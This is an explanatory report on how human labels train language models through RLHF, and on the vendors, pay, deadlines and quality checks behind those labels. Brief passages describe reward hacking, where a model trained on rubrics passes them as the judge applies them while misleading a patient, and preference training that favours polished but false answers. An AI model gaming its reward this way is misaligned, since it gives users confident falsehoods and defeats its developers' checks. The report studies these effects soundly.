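# The quality of human data labelling for AI training and the role of experts in checking facts

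## What human labels are and how they train a language model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. This teaches it grammar, many facts and some reasoning, but doesn't make it good at answering people, since a plausible continuation of a question on the internet may well be another question. Developers fix this in a second stage, called post-training, and much of the data for it comes from people who write answers or judge them. Each recorded judgement is a label. The people who supply labels are called raters, annotators or labellers; this report calls them raters. Many work through vendors, which are companies that recruit raters and sell their labels to AI developers.

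Suppose a rater must choose between two answers to a question from someone who takes low-dose aspirin for their heart and wants to know whether ibuprofen is fine for a headache. Answer A says, in three warm, well-organised paragraphs, that the two drugs work in different ways and so don't interact. Answer B says, in two flat sentences, that ibuprofen can block aspirin's effect on blood platelets and that the person should ask a pharmacist about timing or another painkiller. Only B is right about the interaction, which is the point that matters, but A looks better to a rater who knows no pharmacology and doesn't spend a few minutes searching.

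A preference label records which of two or more answers a rater judged better overall. That judgment combines tone, layout, length, completeness and truth, so nobody who later trains a model on the label can tell which of them decided the choice.

The same question could produce other kinds of label. A rater could write an ideal answer from scratch, as a demonstration for the model to imitate. A rater could also take a single claim from answer A ("aspirin and ibuprofen do not interact") and mark it false, which is a factuality label. Or a pharmacist could write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring any answer to the question. The criteria might be that the answer mentions the effect on platelets, does not tell the person to stop the aspirin, and sends them to a professional. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric methods,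 notes that the finest-grained rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition, which suits factual accuracy because a judge can verify each item separately. The judge is now usually another language model, so people often contribute only the rubric.

Preference labels became the main kind of human label because people can easily judge many things that they could not write down as an exact scoring rule, as the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains. For example, most people can pick which of two answers to a worried patient they prefer, even though nobody has a formula for a good one.

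### From a click to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those choices into a change in the model's behaviour. It has three steps:

1. Collect pairs. Raters see a prompt with two answers and record which they prefer, many thousands of times over.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a second model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. Developers adjust it until its numbers predict the raters' choices.
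3. Train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater takes part in this step.

The link between choices and numbers in step 2 is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

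Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If the reward model gives the polished ibuprofen answer (A) 2.0 and the plain one (B) 1.0, the gap is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will pick A. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is −ln(0.27), about 1.31, and the correction pushes the two scores closer together. If 90 raters in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(90/10), about 2.2.

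The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. It has no term for whether an answer is true. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying assumption that each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population of raters. If most of that population would prefer the wrong answer, a reward model that scores the wrong answer higher has fitted its data correctly.

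Step 3 amplifies the raters' preference. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, so training maximises the reward minus β times log(new probability of the answer / old probability), where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the exact optimum, the new odds of writing A instead of B equal the old odds times e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1, which corresponds to raters splitting 73 to 27, multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a 73 to 27 split still pushes the model towards writing the polished answer nearly always, rather than 73% of the time.

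Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that uses the same labelled pairs to update the language model without fitting a separate reward model.

### InstructGPT, the template

OpenAI set the pattern in March 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, an efficient way to collect comparisons because ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs. OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings, then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 further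 prompts with no human labels.

The results made RLHF standard. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. Raters who had supplied no training data liked it about as much, so the model had not merely learned the particular preferences of the 40 people who had. Still, these win rates measure only rater preference, which is what the model was trained to satisfy.

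OpenAI's rating form had a yes-or-no box for "hallucination", meaning made-up information, so the company collected a kind of factuality label. But it trained the reward model only on the rankings. A fabricated detail could count against an answer only if the rater noticed it and ranked the answer lower. OpenAI also told raters producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. For the final evaluation, it reversed that order and told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, Ouyang and colleagues say, this was what they really cared about.

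InstructGPT was still more truthful than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should draw only on the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the gains were smaller, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. These results suggest that ordinary preference labels carry some information about truth, because raters dislike the falsehoods they catch.

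### The mix of labels in 2026

Much of that template has since changed. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) report that DPO and automatically checkable rewards entered the published recipes in 2024, and that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems became dominant in 2025. In 2026, several laboratories train a set of specialist models and merge them into one. In the accompanying conversation, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert, who has written a textbook on RLHF, thinks that developers now use few human demonstrations and probably still some human preference data, and that the reward model is no longer the main target of training. Part of this is guesswork, since the closed laboratories publish little. Timbers is less sure that evidence drove the change. He suspects that some of the move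 away from preferences is fashion, since Nvidia kept a traditional RLHF stage for Nemotron 3 Super and saw large gains from it.

Two other sources of reward have replaced much of the human feedback used in training, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes them alongside it. Verifiable rewards come from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. Rubric rewards extend the idea to open-ended questions by having a language model judge the answer on each criterion and combining the verdicts into a single number. They therefore depend heavily on the judge. Rubrics also share the basic problem of preference labels because, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, training pushes a model to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, even if that differs from what the rubric's writer wanted. If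 the pharmacist's list for the ibuprofen question awards points for mentioning platelets but deducts none for false reassurance, an answer can earn every point and still mislead the patient.

For a sense of how the parts fit together, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model released in June, is unusually detailed. For general helpfulness and safety, the developers combined three signals:

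- a reward model trained only on human preference data, which raters from several vendors supplied as scores from 1 to 5
- language-model judges, mostly with rubrics, which the team could adjust quickly without waiting for new human data
- verifiable rewards for instructions that a program can check, such as "use fewer than 10 words"

Instead of simply adding these up, they counted a less important reward for some prompts only when the model's answers tied on a more important one, and they gave an unsafe answer the minimum reward however well it read. An audit shows why such rules were useful, since the reward model still gave 3 or more out of 5 to 87.8% of the answers that broke the safety policy. This finding is about safety, not facts, but it shows the same weakness, which is that a score for overall preference can't be relied on to enforce any one requirement.

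According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model. For tasks that a program can't check, the language model itself judges answers using rubrics, and the developers report better results from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

The older method still performs well, though. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models with only the Bradley-Terry formula and beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. Human raters checked a small core of pairs under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine whenever a task involved facts. Language models then used those human labels as a guide for sorting a much larger pool, from which 26 million pairs were kept. DeepSeek's and Skywork's teams both report on their own products, but their accounts agree that each model now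 needs fewer human labels and that each label guides more machine judgements than before. A mistake in a human label can therefore affect more of those judgements.

### Factual accuracy and truthfulness

Factual accuracy and truthfulness need separating here, though people use the terms almost interchangeably. Factual accuracy is the share of an answer's checkable claims that are true. Truthfulness is a model's tendency to make claims it has good grounds for and to indicate when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

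A model can give an accurate answer without being truthful. For example, it might guess that a small town's footbridge opened in 1931, state the date without any sign of doubt, and happen to be right. It can also be truthful but inaccurate, as when it repeats a misprinted date from a normally reliable reference work.

Researchers use these terms differently. Ouyang and colleagues use "truthfulness" to mean that a model's statements are true, which is closer to factual accuracy. They didn't try to measure honesty because that would mean comparing what a model writes with what it believes, and they couldn't inspect its beliefs. Microsoft AI uses "honesty" for something close to truthfulness as defined above, meaning that the model answers correctly when it knows and hedges appropriately when it doesn't. Its training method lets a developer aim for this without looking inside the model.

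The developers first build a reference answer for each factual question by automated search and verification. A language-model judge then grades each response for correctness and confidence. A confident, correct answer gets the highest reward. A correct but hesitant answer gets less, which discourages hedging everything. Declining to answer is neutral, and a confident falsehood gets the largest penalty. A lucky guess on the footbridge question would get the full reward, but over thousands of questions the penalties for wrong guesses add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is +1 for confident and right, 0 for declining, and −2 for confident and wrong. A confident guess with probability p of being right then gets p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is better than declining only when p is above two-thirds. A model that maximises this reward will answer when it is fairly sure and otherwise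 decline, provided that the reference answers are correct.

A preference label records only which answer the rater preferred. The rater with the ibuprofen question chose between a polished answer and a plain one, with no reference answer and no separate box for confidence. The preferred answer won't always be the true one. The effect on the finished model depends on when the two differ and whether the model learns the difference.

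## How data vendors recruit, pay and check raters

Whether a rater catches the false claim about ibuprofen depends on what the rater knows, how many minutes the task allows, and what happens to raters who take longer. Developers and vendors decide most of this before any rater sees an answer.

Suppose a developer wants to improve its model's answers to questions about medicines. It places two orders with a vendor, one for preference labels on 10,000 pairs of answers and the other for factuality labels on every claim in 1,000 answers.

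### One order from start to finish

The developer first specifies the kinds of prompt, the kind of rater, the number of labels, the deadline and the price. From this the vendor writes guidelines that define what "better" means. Outsiders rarely see these guidelines, but *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) quotes leaked guides for a project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. According to one guide, an excellent answer understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

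Next the vendor recruits raters. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor that began as a recruiting marketplace, automates much of this. *Mercor*, Kim's profile of the company, which the investment firm Contrary updated in February 2026, describes a 20-minute video interview in which an AI voice agent goes through the applicant's CV, tests specific skills and asks follow-up questions. Applicants can retake it up to three times. Those who pass go through identity and background checks and sign a confidentiality agreement. A physician who has passed an assessment of diagnostic reasoning doesn't have to repeat it for each new project. An interview like this can test whether a pharmacist knows how ibuprofen affects aspirin, but not whether they will still be looking things up on their two-hundredth task of the week.

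On Project Lily, raters pick a task from a dashboard and read the user's prompt. They summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. Writing the summary at least forces them to read the prompt. Raters can escalate a prompt that raises safety concerns or contains personal information.

Vendors check raters' work by mixing in gold questions, which have known answers, comparing raters' answers with one another or having reviewers reread a sample. On OpenAI's projects, the reviewers are contractors too. Raters who do badly may lose access to the project, sometimes until they pass a new test. Vendors discard or redo the labels they reject and deliver the rest.

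Orders for preference labels and for fact-checking both go through these stages, but fact-checking needs more at almost every one. For a preference label, a rater can read two answers, choose one and write a line of explanation without opening another page. For factuality labels, someone must split the answer into claims, and a rater must then find and record a source for each. A second rater should check each claim without seeing the first verdict. Raters also need to be allowed to skip claims, because a forced guess looks the same as an informed verdict in the data.

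Checking facts can cost far more per item than collecting preferences. Suppose, for illustration, that raters earn $40 an hour. If a preference label takes three minutes, it costs $2 in pay, and an order of 10,000 labels costs $20,000. If an answer contains eight claims and two raters each spend ten minutes on every claim, checking that answer takes 160 minutes and costs about $107. An order of 1,000 answers then costs about $107,000. A buyer facing that bill might be tempted to shorten the time, drop the sources or stop raters from skipping items.

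Raters on Google projects have described all three. Much of their testimony comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a joint study by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA). One worker employed through the subcontractor Digitive described doing fact-checks all day, with five minutes for each. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at the contractor GlobalLogic, recalled managers telling raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini, Google's own model, instead of researching it. According to the study, which cites TechCrunch, Google also changed its rule on specialist material in late 2024. Raters without "critical expertise" had previously passed such tasks to someone better informed, but the new policy encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A rater given the ibuprofen question could therefore approve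 answer A's layout and tone without having a view on its pharmacology.

Another interview in the study shows why a fact-checking order should require sources. A response evaluator at a GlobalLogic subcontractor had seen a model recommend ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause, and called the claim "completely false". But according to the American Academy of Neurology's 2013 guideline on the condition, ginkgo probably helps, based on evidence from hospital patients with schizophrenia. The evaluator had good reason to worry about people treating themselves, but labelling the claim "false" without a source would have trained the model on a doubtful judgment. A rater who had to look for a source might have found the guideline.

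### Where the raters come from

Clients can also get labels without a vendor. The cheapest paid method is mass crowdwork, on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people choose short tasks and do them for a fixed price. It works well when almost anyone would give the same answer, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle. It is a poor way to fill the medicines orders because the client usually knows very little about who is answering.

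Managed networks recruit and supervise raters, and are responsible to the client for the results. Firms such as Telus, GlobalLogic and WeLocalize mostly supply generalists, while Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake and Turing compete to supply specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers. There can be more than one company between the developer and the rater. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi, hires some raters itself and others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A rater hired through Digitive who finds a Gemini instruction ambiguous therefore has two companies between them and the people at Google who could explain it.

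Research panels such as Prolific developed around academic surveys and experiments. Clients can choose participants by traits such as country, age or occupation, so a panel is a sensible way to find out what a population prefers. It is less useful for checking a claim that only a pharmacist can assess, unless the panel has enough pharmacists and the client tests their knowledge.

In-house raters can work near the engineers who will train models on their labels, which makes it easier to fix a bad guideline quickly. Labelling in-house also keeps the developer's plans private. But few developers would want to keep specialists such as tax lawyers or marine biologists on the payroll for occasional questions.

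Open voting platforms such as Arena do not pay their voters. They can collect huge numbers of preferences from people who ask their own questions, but they do not screen voters or require them to check an answer before choosing. Surge AI, which sells ratings from paid raters, has criticised the use of Arena's votes as a measure of quality.

The specialists come from a difficult job market. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a side job, and new graduates with advanced degrees. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* covers reporters who have taken up the work, including one who worked for Meta. These specialists are skilled, but many may find it hard to refuse an unreasonable deadline.

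### The market since Meta bought into Scale AI

Scale AI was the best-known supplier until 2025, with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its customers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's superintelligence lab. Kim reports that OpenAI and Google then cut ties with Scale because Meta competes with them. Their concern is understandable, because a developer's specifications show which subjects it thinks its model is bad at, and its guidelines show how it hopes to improve the model.

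Surge AI and Mercor picked up much of the business. Scale sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former Scale employee had downloaded confidential documents on customer strategy before joining Mercor.

Mercor also had a confidentiality problem in March 2026, when it suffered a supply-chain attack, in which intruders reach a company through outside software or services. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and still hadn't resumed it in July. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, says Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. The two best-documented customer losses in this market were therefore over confidentiality rather than label accuracy.

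Mercor grew anyway. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. These figures come from one of Mercor's financial documents, as reported by the news site The Information and relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

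Kim's profile gives figures, mostly from 2024 or 2025, for the other large vendors. It describes a growing market from an investor's point of view. The sizes of the rater pools are best read as upper limits, since they may include people who have an account with a vendor but don't work for it.

| Vendor | People it can call on | Revenue | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | about 1 million annotators | over $1.2 billion in 2024 | profitable, without outside funding |
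| Scale AI | no figure in Kim's profile | about $870 million in 2024 | 49% belongs to Meta |
| Mercor | over 30,000 experts in October 2025 | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion valuation in November 2026 |
| Turing | over 3 million software developers | about $300 million a year in early 2025 | $2.2 billion valuation in March 2025 |
| Handshake | 18 million students and alumni | no figure in Kim's profile | began selling labels in 2025 |

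Turing and Handshake, like Mercor, began by matching people with jobs. So did Micro1, a smaller rival whose annualised revenue rose from $7 million to $100 million during 2025. This suggests that qualified people are now in short supply, and that a company with millions of CVs has an advantage over one with good labelling software. *The AI 100* (2026), a ranking of private AI companies by Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners, named Handshake "Best Pivot". Investors are also backing vendors that did not start in recruitment, such as Snorkel AI, which raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

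Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. Mercor has a commercial interest in this claim. The revenue figures support it so far, but the company's own plans are more cautious. Mercor told investors that model developers would supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces where a model can practise tasks and get a score without a human judging every attempt. It is also courting ordinary businesses that want to test AI agents, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that it wants Chinese developers as clients. The revenue forecast might mean only that Mercor expects sales to new customers to grow faster than sales to existing ones,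 but it could also mean that Mercor expects the laboratories to need fewer human labels.

### Pay, deadlines and care

A rater who earns $2 per label and spends three minutes on each makes $40 an hour. If the rater spends fifteen minutes on each to check the facts, the rate falls to $8 an hour. Pay per task therefore penalises raters for doing the checking that a fact-checking job requires. It also makes it harder to see how little people earn. The Nation points out that a $50 assignment might take six hours or sixteen, and that even well-meaning clients underestimate the time. It also cites an estimate that Mechanical Turk workers have made $2 an hour on average.

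Hourly pay should fix this, and most managed networks use it, but rates vary widely. Mercor's experts averaged $85 an hour in October 2025, according to Kim. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man who judged answers for correctness, conciseness and suitability at a subsidiary of Scale AI for $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also found a median of $15 among the American workers they surveyed. The lowest pay at Google's contractors has barely changed in years. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, put the lowest pay for rating Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, at $14. A Telus search rater in Missouri was still earning $14 in 2025.

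Mercor said that it paid out more than $1.5 million a day, which at $85 an hour buys about 17,600 hours. That averages about 35 minutes a day for each of its 30,000 active experts, though some presumably work full days while many others wait for work. Mercor pays contractors roughly two-thirds of its revenue, so a developer probably pays around $128 for an hour that earns the expert $85. The company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% by 2030. It can raise the margin by selling more things that don't need an expert's time, by charging more or by paying experts a smaller share.

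AWU-CWA and TechEquity provide the fullest account of how deadlines affect the work. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The researchers recruited them through social media and worker networks, after testing the questions on union members. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, and the union wants to organise this workforce, so the percentages can't be generalised to the whole industry. The study includes no replies from the vendors. It is most useful for its detailed descriptions of how the rules work, which match across several companies.

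Of the respondents, 69% had to meet "average estimated times", targets for how long each kind of task should take. More than half of them said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker said that raters might be allowed five minutes to check a YouTube video for rule-breaking, even if the video lasts three hours. According to the worker, Telus pays for only five minutes if the check takes ten, so raters with an hourly wage are in effect paid per task.

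Outlier, a platform that Scale AI runs, had harsher rules. On some projects, tasks expired after an hour and raters earned nothing for them. On others, raters had two hours to make the model fail and earned nothing if they couldn't. The second rule creates bias as well as time pressure, because a rater who is running out of time has a financial incentive to call a borderline answer a failure.

Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% earned anything while no tasks were available. Someone who works the median 29 paid hours at $15 an hour makes $435 a week, but eight additional hours of unpaid waiting would bring the real rate below $12. This unpaid time adds to the pressure on raters to accept any task that comes up, including one they don't understand.

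They also have reason to fear losing access. About 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker was locked out for three months, received what looked like a form letter from the support team, and got back in only because a friendly manager intervened. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of answers that came up. It is rational for raters to put the time limit first when it is precise and the standards are vague.

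Some quality problems begin with the client. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of the people who commission data work, argues for changes in how they design and manage annotation tasks, partly because current practice harms the data. A fact-checker in Florida made a similar complaint to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, saying that instructions went through three or four revisions in quick succession. Raters can't apply a rule consistently if it changes while they work, and this worker guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of the poor or unusable work.

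The survey records what workers believed about their own accuracy, and none of this evidence measures how many labels were wrong. A rushed rater may still get most answers right, but the evidence makes it hard to assume that a label sold as a fact-check came from someone who had time to check the facts.

### Unqualified raters, pasted answers and sabotage

AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. "Regularly" is a slight overstatement, since the figure includes 37% who said this happened at least once a month. Still, 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

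Hiring specialists doesn't help if managers ignore their expertise. A biologist with a doctorate said that the vendor had advertised for experts in particular areas of biology, then gave people without advanced degrees nearly all the same work. At Outlier, a reviewer with no expertise in business marked down a business expert's answer. Managers preferred the expert to do more tasks and raise the average score, because handling the expert's appeal properly would have taken more work. In 2024, half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers made similar complaints to The Christian Science Monitor, saying they felt that the company had not treated them as professionals.

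Some raters use chatbots to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs over it. One admitted doing it and shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said they had seen it "all the time". The projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, so the practice could be limited to a few dozen people or affect a large fraction of the labels. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

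Raters who use AI are difficult to catch. According to a leaked guide, reviewers must not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". Contractors told Cox that the signs include repetitive wording, certain habits of punctuation and very fast work, but these would also fit a quick rater with a formal style. Under the guide, reviewers must not tell a rater why they suspect AI, since that would help cheats avoid detection. This is a reasonable security measure, but it means that honest raters can lose their income without learning why. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, made the same complaint to AWU-CWA and TechEquity about suspensions there.

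A rater on an OpenAI project can lose the job for asking a chatbot, but Lauzon says GlobalLogic's managers told raters on Google's models to ask one and finish within five minutes. If a rater checks Gemini's answers by asking Gemini, a mistake that the model makes consistently will pass as a confirmed fact. This is worse than ordinary carelessness because it will bias the work of every rater who uses the method in the same direction.

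Cox also spoke to a contractor who felt guilty about having worked for various AI companies. This person sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too. That may be right for the random choices, since other raters can outvote them, but only if the vendor buys more than one label for each pair, which costs more.

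### What outsiders cannot see

Google publishes the manual that its roughly 16,000 contract raters use to score search results (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*). By contrast, the guidelines for rating chatbot answers mostly reach the public through leaks. Vendors also publish very little about how many labels they reject, how often reviewers overturn a verdict, or what their audits find.

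The figures that vendors release can be misleading. Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025 and had over 30,000 active experts in October 2025. The ratio of these figures, about one in sixteen, is not a reliable acceptance rate, because the dates don't match and the first figure includes people whom Mercor assessed for other companies' hiring teams. Even a true acceptance rate would measure only how selective the vendor was, not how accurate the labels were.

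Raters could fill in some of the gaps, but confidentiality agreements limit what they can say, and even talking to one another can be risky. Fortune (2025) covers a complaint alleging that GlobalLogic illegally silenced workers over pay. Levario, a team leader among Google's "super-raters", said the company introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions.

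A developer can check a vendor's labels itself by planting gold questions, whose answers it already knows, in an order, or by paying a second vendor to relabel a sample and comparing the two sets of labels. People who only use the finished model cannot run these checks, so they have to trust the labels.

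## Measuring the quality of labels

Developers can measure accuracy, which is how often a rater's label is right, by including questions with known answers in the work they send to a vendor. They can also pay a second vendor to relabel a sample, which measures agreement, or how often two raters give the same label. Raters can agree and still be wrong. For example, two people who don't know pharmacology might both choose a well-written but incorrect answer about ibuprofen.

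People in the industry also use "quality" to mean consistency, which is whether a rater would give the same item the same label next week, and validity, which is whether the label measures what the buyer wants to know. A rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent, but the labels are useless to a buyer who wants to know which answer is more accurate. A figure such as "95% quality" means little unless the vendor explains which of these it measured.

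### Accuracy and gold questions

Suppose the 1,000 answers in the developer's fact-checking order contain 8,000 claims, of which 90% are true. A rater who marks every claim true without reading them is right 90% of the time, but misses all 800 false claims that the developer ordered the check to find.

Gold questions may not expose a rater who marks every claim true. If the vendor mixes in 20 with the same share of true claims as the rest of the order, 18 true and two false, this rater gets 18 right. A careful rater who is right 95% of the time averages 19, so the two are hard to tell apart. If the vendor uses ten true and ten false claims instead, the careless rater gets 10 right and the careful one still averages 19. Scoring true and false claims separately also helps, because the careless rater gets every true claim right and every false one wrong.

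Vendors can also use gold questions to decide pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater who chooses how hard to work and a company that can judge that effort only from the gold questions. They conclude that a gold question must have an answer that is certain, or a thoughtful rater can fail it. It should also look like the ordinary tasks, or raters can save their effort for the test. Deliberately adding false claims to a set makes this second requirement somewhat harder to meet, since a rater who notices that the obvious falsehoods are usually tests can watch for them. The false claims therefore need to be about as subtle as those in real answers.

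The researchers tested disguised gold questions on 90 people from Prolific. Each person judged which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both right. For half the raters, the gold questions looked like all the others. The other half saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. With the disguised questions, raters who passed were right on 92.2% of the remaining pairs, and raters who failed were right on 81.1%. With the obvious checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions therefore separated good raters from poor ones better, though the sample was small and the remaining pairs had fairly clear answers. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the money made anyone more careful.

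In theory, the number of gold questions a company needs depends on how it pays raters. With a single pass mark, a rater who is comfortably above it can put in less effort and still pass. The company's loss from not seeing effort directly then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues show that the loss shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, if pay rises steadily with the score. Going from 25 gold questions to 100 would cut the loss to about 42% of its original size with a pass mark, and to 25% with the sliding scale. A pass mark does hold raters to a definite standard, however. These rates come from a model in which raters understand the pay scheme and respond to it perfectly, so they are a guide to designing a scheme rather than a forecast of its results.

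Liu and colleagues' paper on gold questions recommends using a few tens of them, or up to a hundred, because a small set is open to cheating. Raters who share information can learn which items recur, answer those carefully and skim the rest.

Finding that many questions by hand is slow, so the researchers used a reward model to pick the pairs it scored with the most certainty, and they suggest that experts then filter these pairs. Without this filtering, a pair that the model scored wrongly but with high certainty could end up in the answer key, and a pharmacist who chose the right answer about ibuprofen would lose the bonus.

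Gold questions don't help with tasks that have no settled answer. The researchers' examples include choosing between two long, competent replies to "What is the history of the bed?", where a rater's considered choice can't be distinguished from a random one. Gold questions are therefore limited to fairly clear cases, and a rater who passes all of them may still do badly on hard cases.

Chatbot users who compare two answers to their own questions are harder still to check, because the company can't plant questions in their conversations or ask them to repeat a choice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and measuring how often the user picks the stronger model's answer. They assume the probability of this is 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and μ is how often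 a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model. But a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or 20% attentive with μ at 1. The company therefore has to estimate μ separately, which Cai and Li think would take a few tens of labels from engineers or language experts. The method could also exclude careful users who prefer the weaker model's style.

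### Agreement and chance

Without known answers, vendors often rely on agreement, but some agreement is luck. Take two raters who each mark 90% of claims true. Even if neither reads a word, both will mark the same claim true 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and false 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

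Kappa is 1 when raters agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If these two raters agree on 86% of claims, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only about 0.22. Out of 100 claims, each rater marks ten false, but they both mark only three of the same claims false. They both mark 83 true and disagree on the other 14.

*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives a kappa of 0.60, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, as a standard minimum for strong agreement, and notes that many texts recommend 0.80. These thresholds are hard to apply when one label is much more common than the other. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked the labels a language model had given to records of AI research agents at work. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the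 time, yet kappa was 0.067 because they judged nearly every label correct. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly 0 on some tasks because one of the two raters gave every item the same verdict.

*AdversaBench* (2026) traces the problem to a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti, who called it a paradox that raters could agree often and still have a low kappa. Researchers often respond by reporting another statistic. Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 50% for a yes-or-no question, while Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that falls as one label becomes more common. For the two raters who agreed on 86% of claims, kappa is 0.22, PABAK is 0.72 and AC1 is 0.83, so a vendor could report any of the three scores for the same labels.

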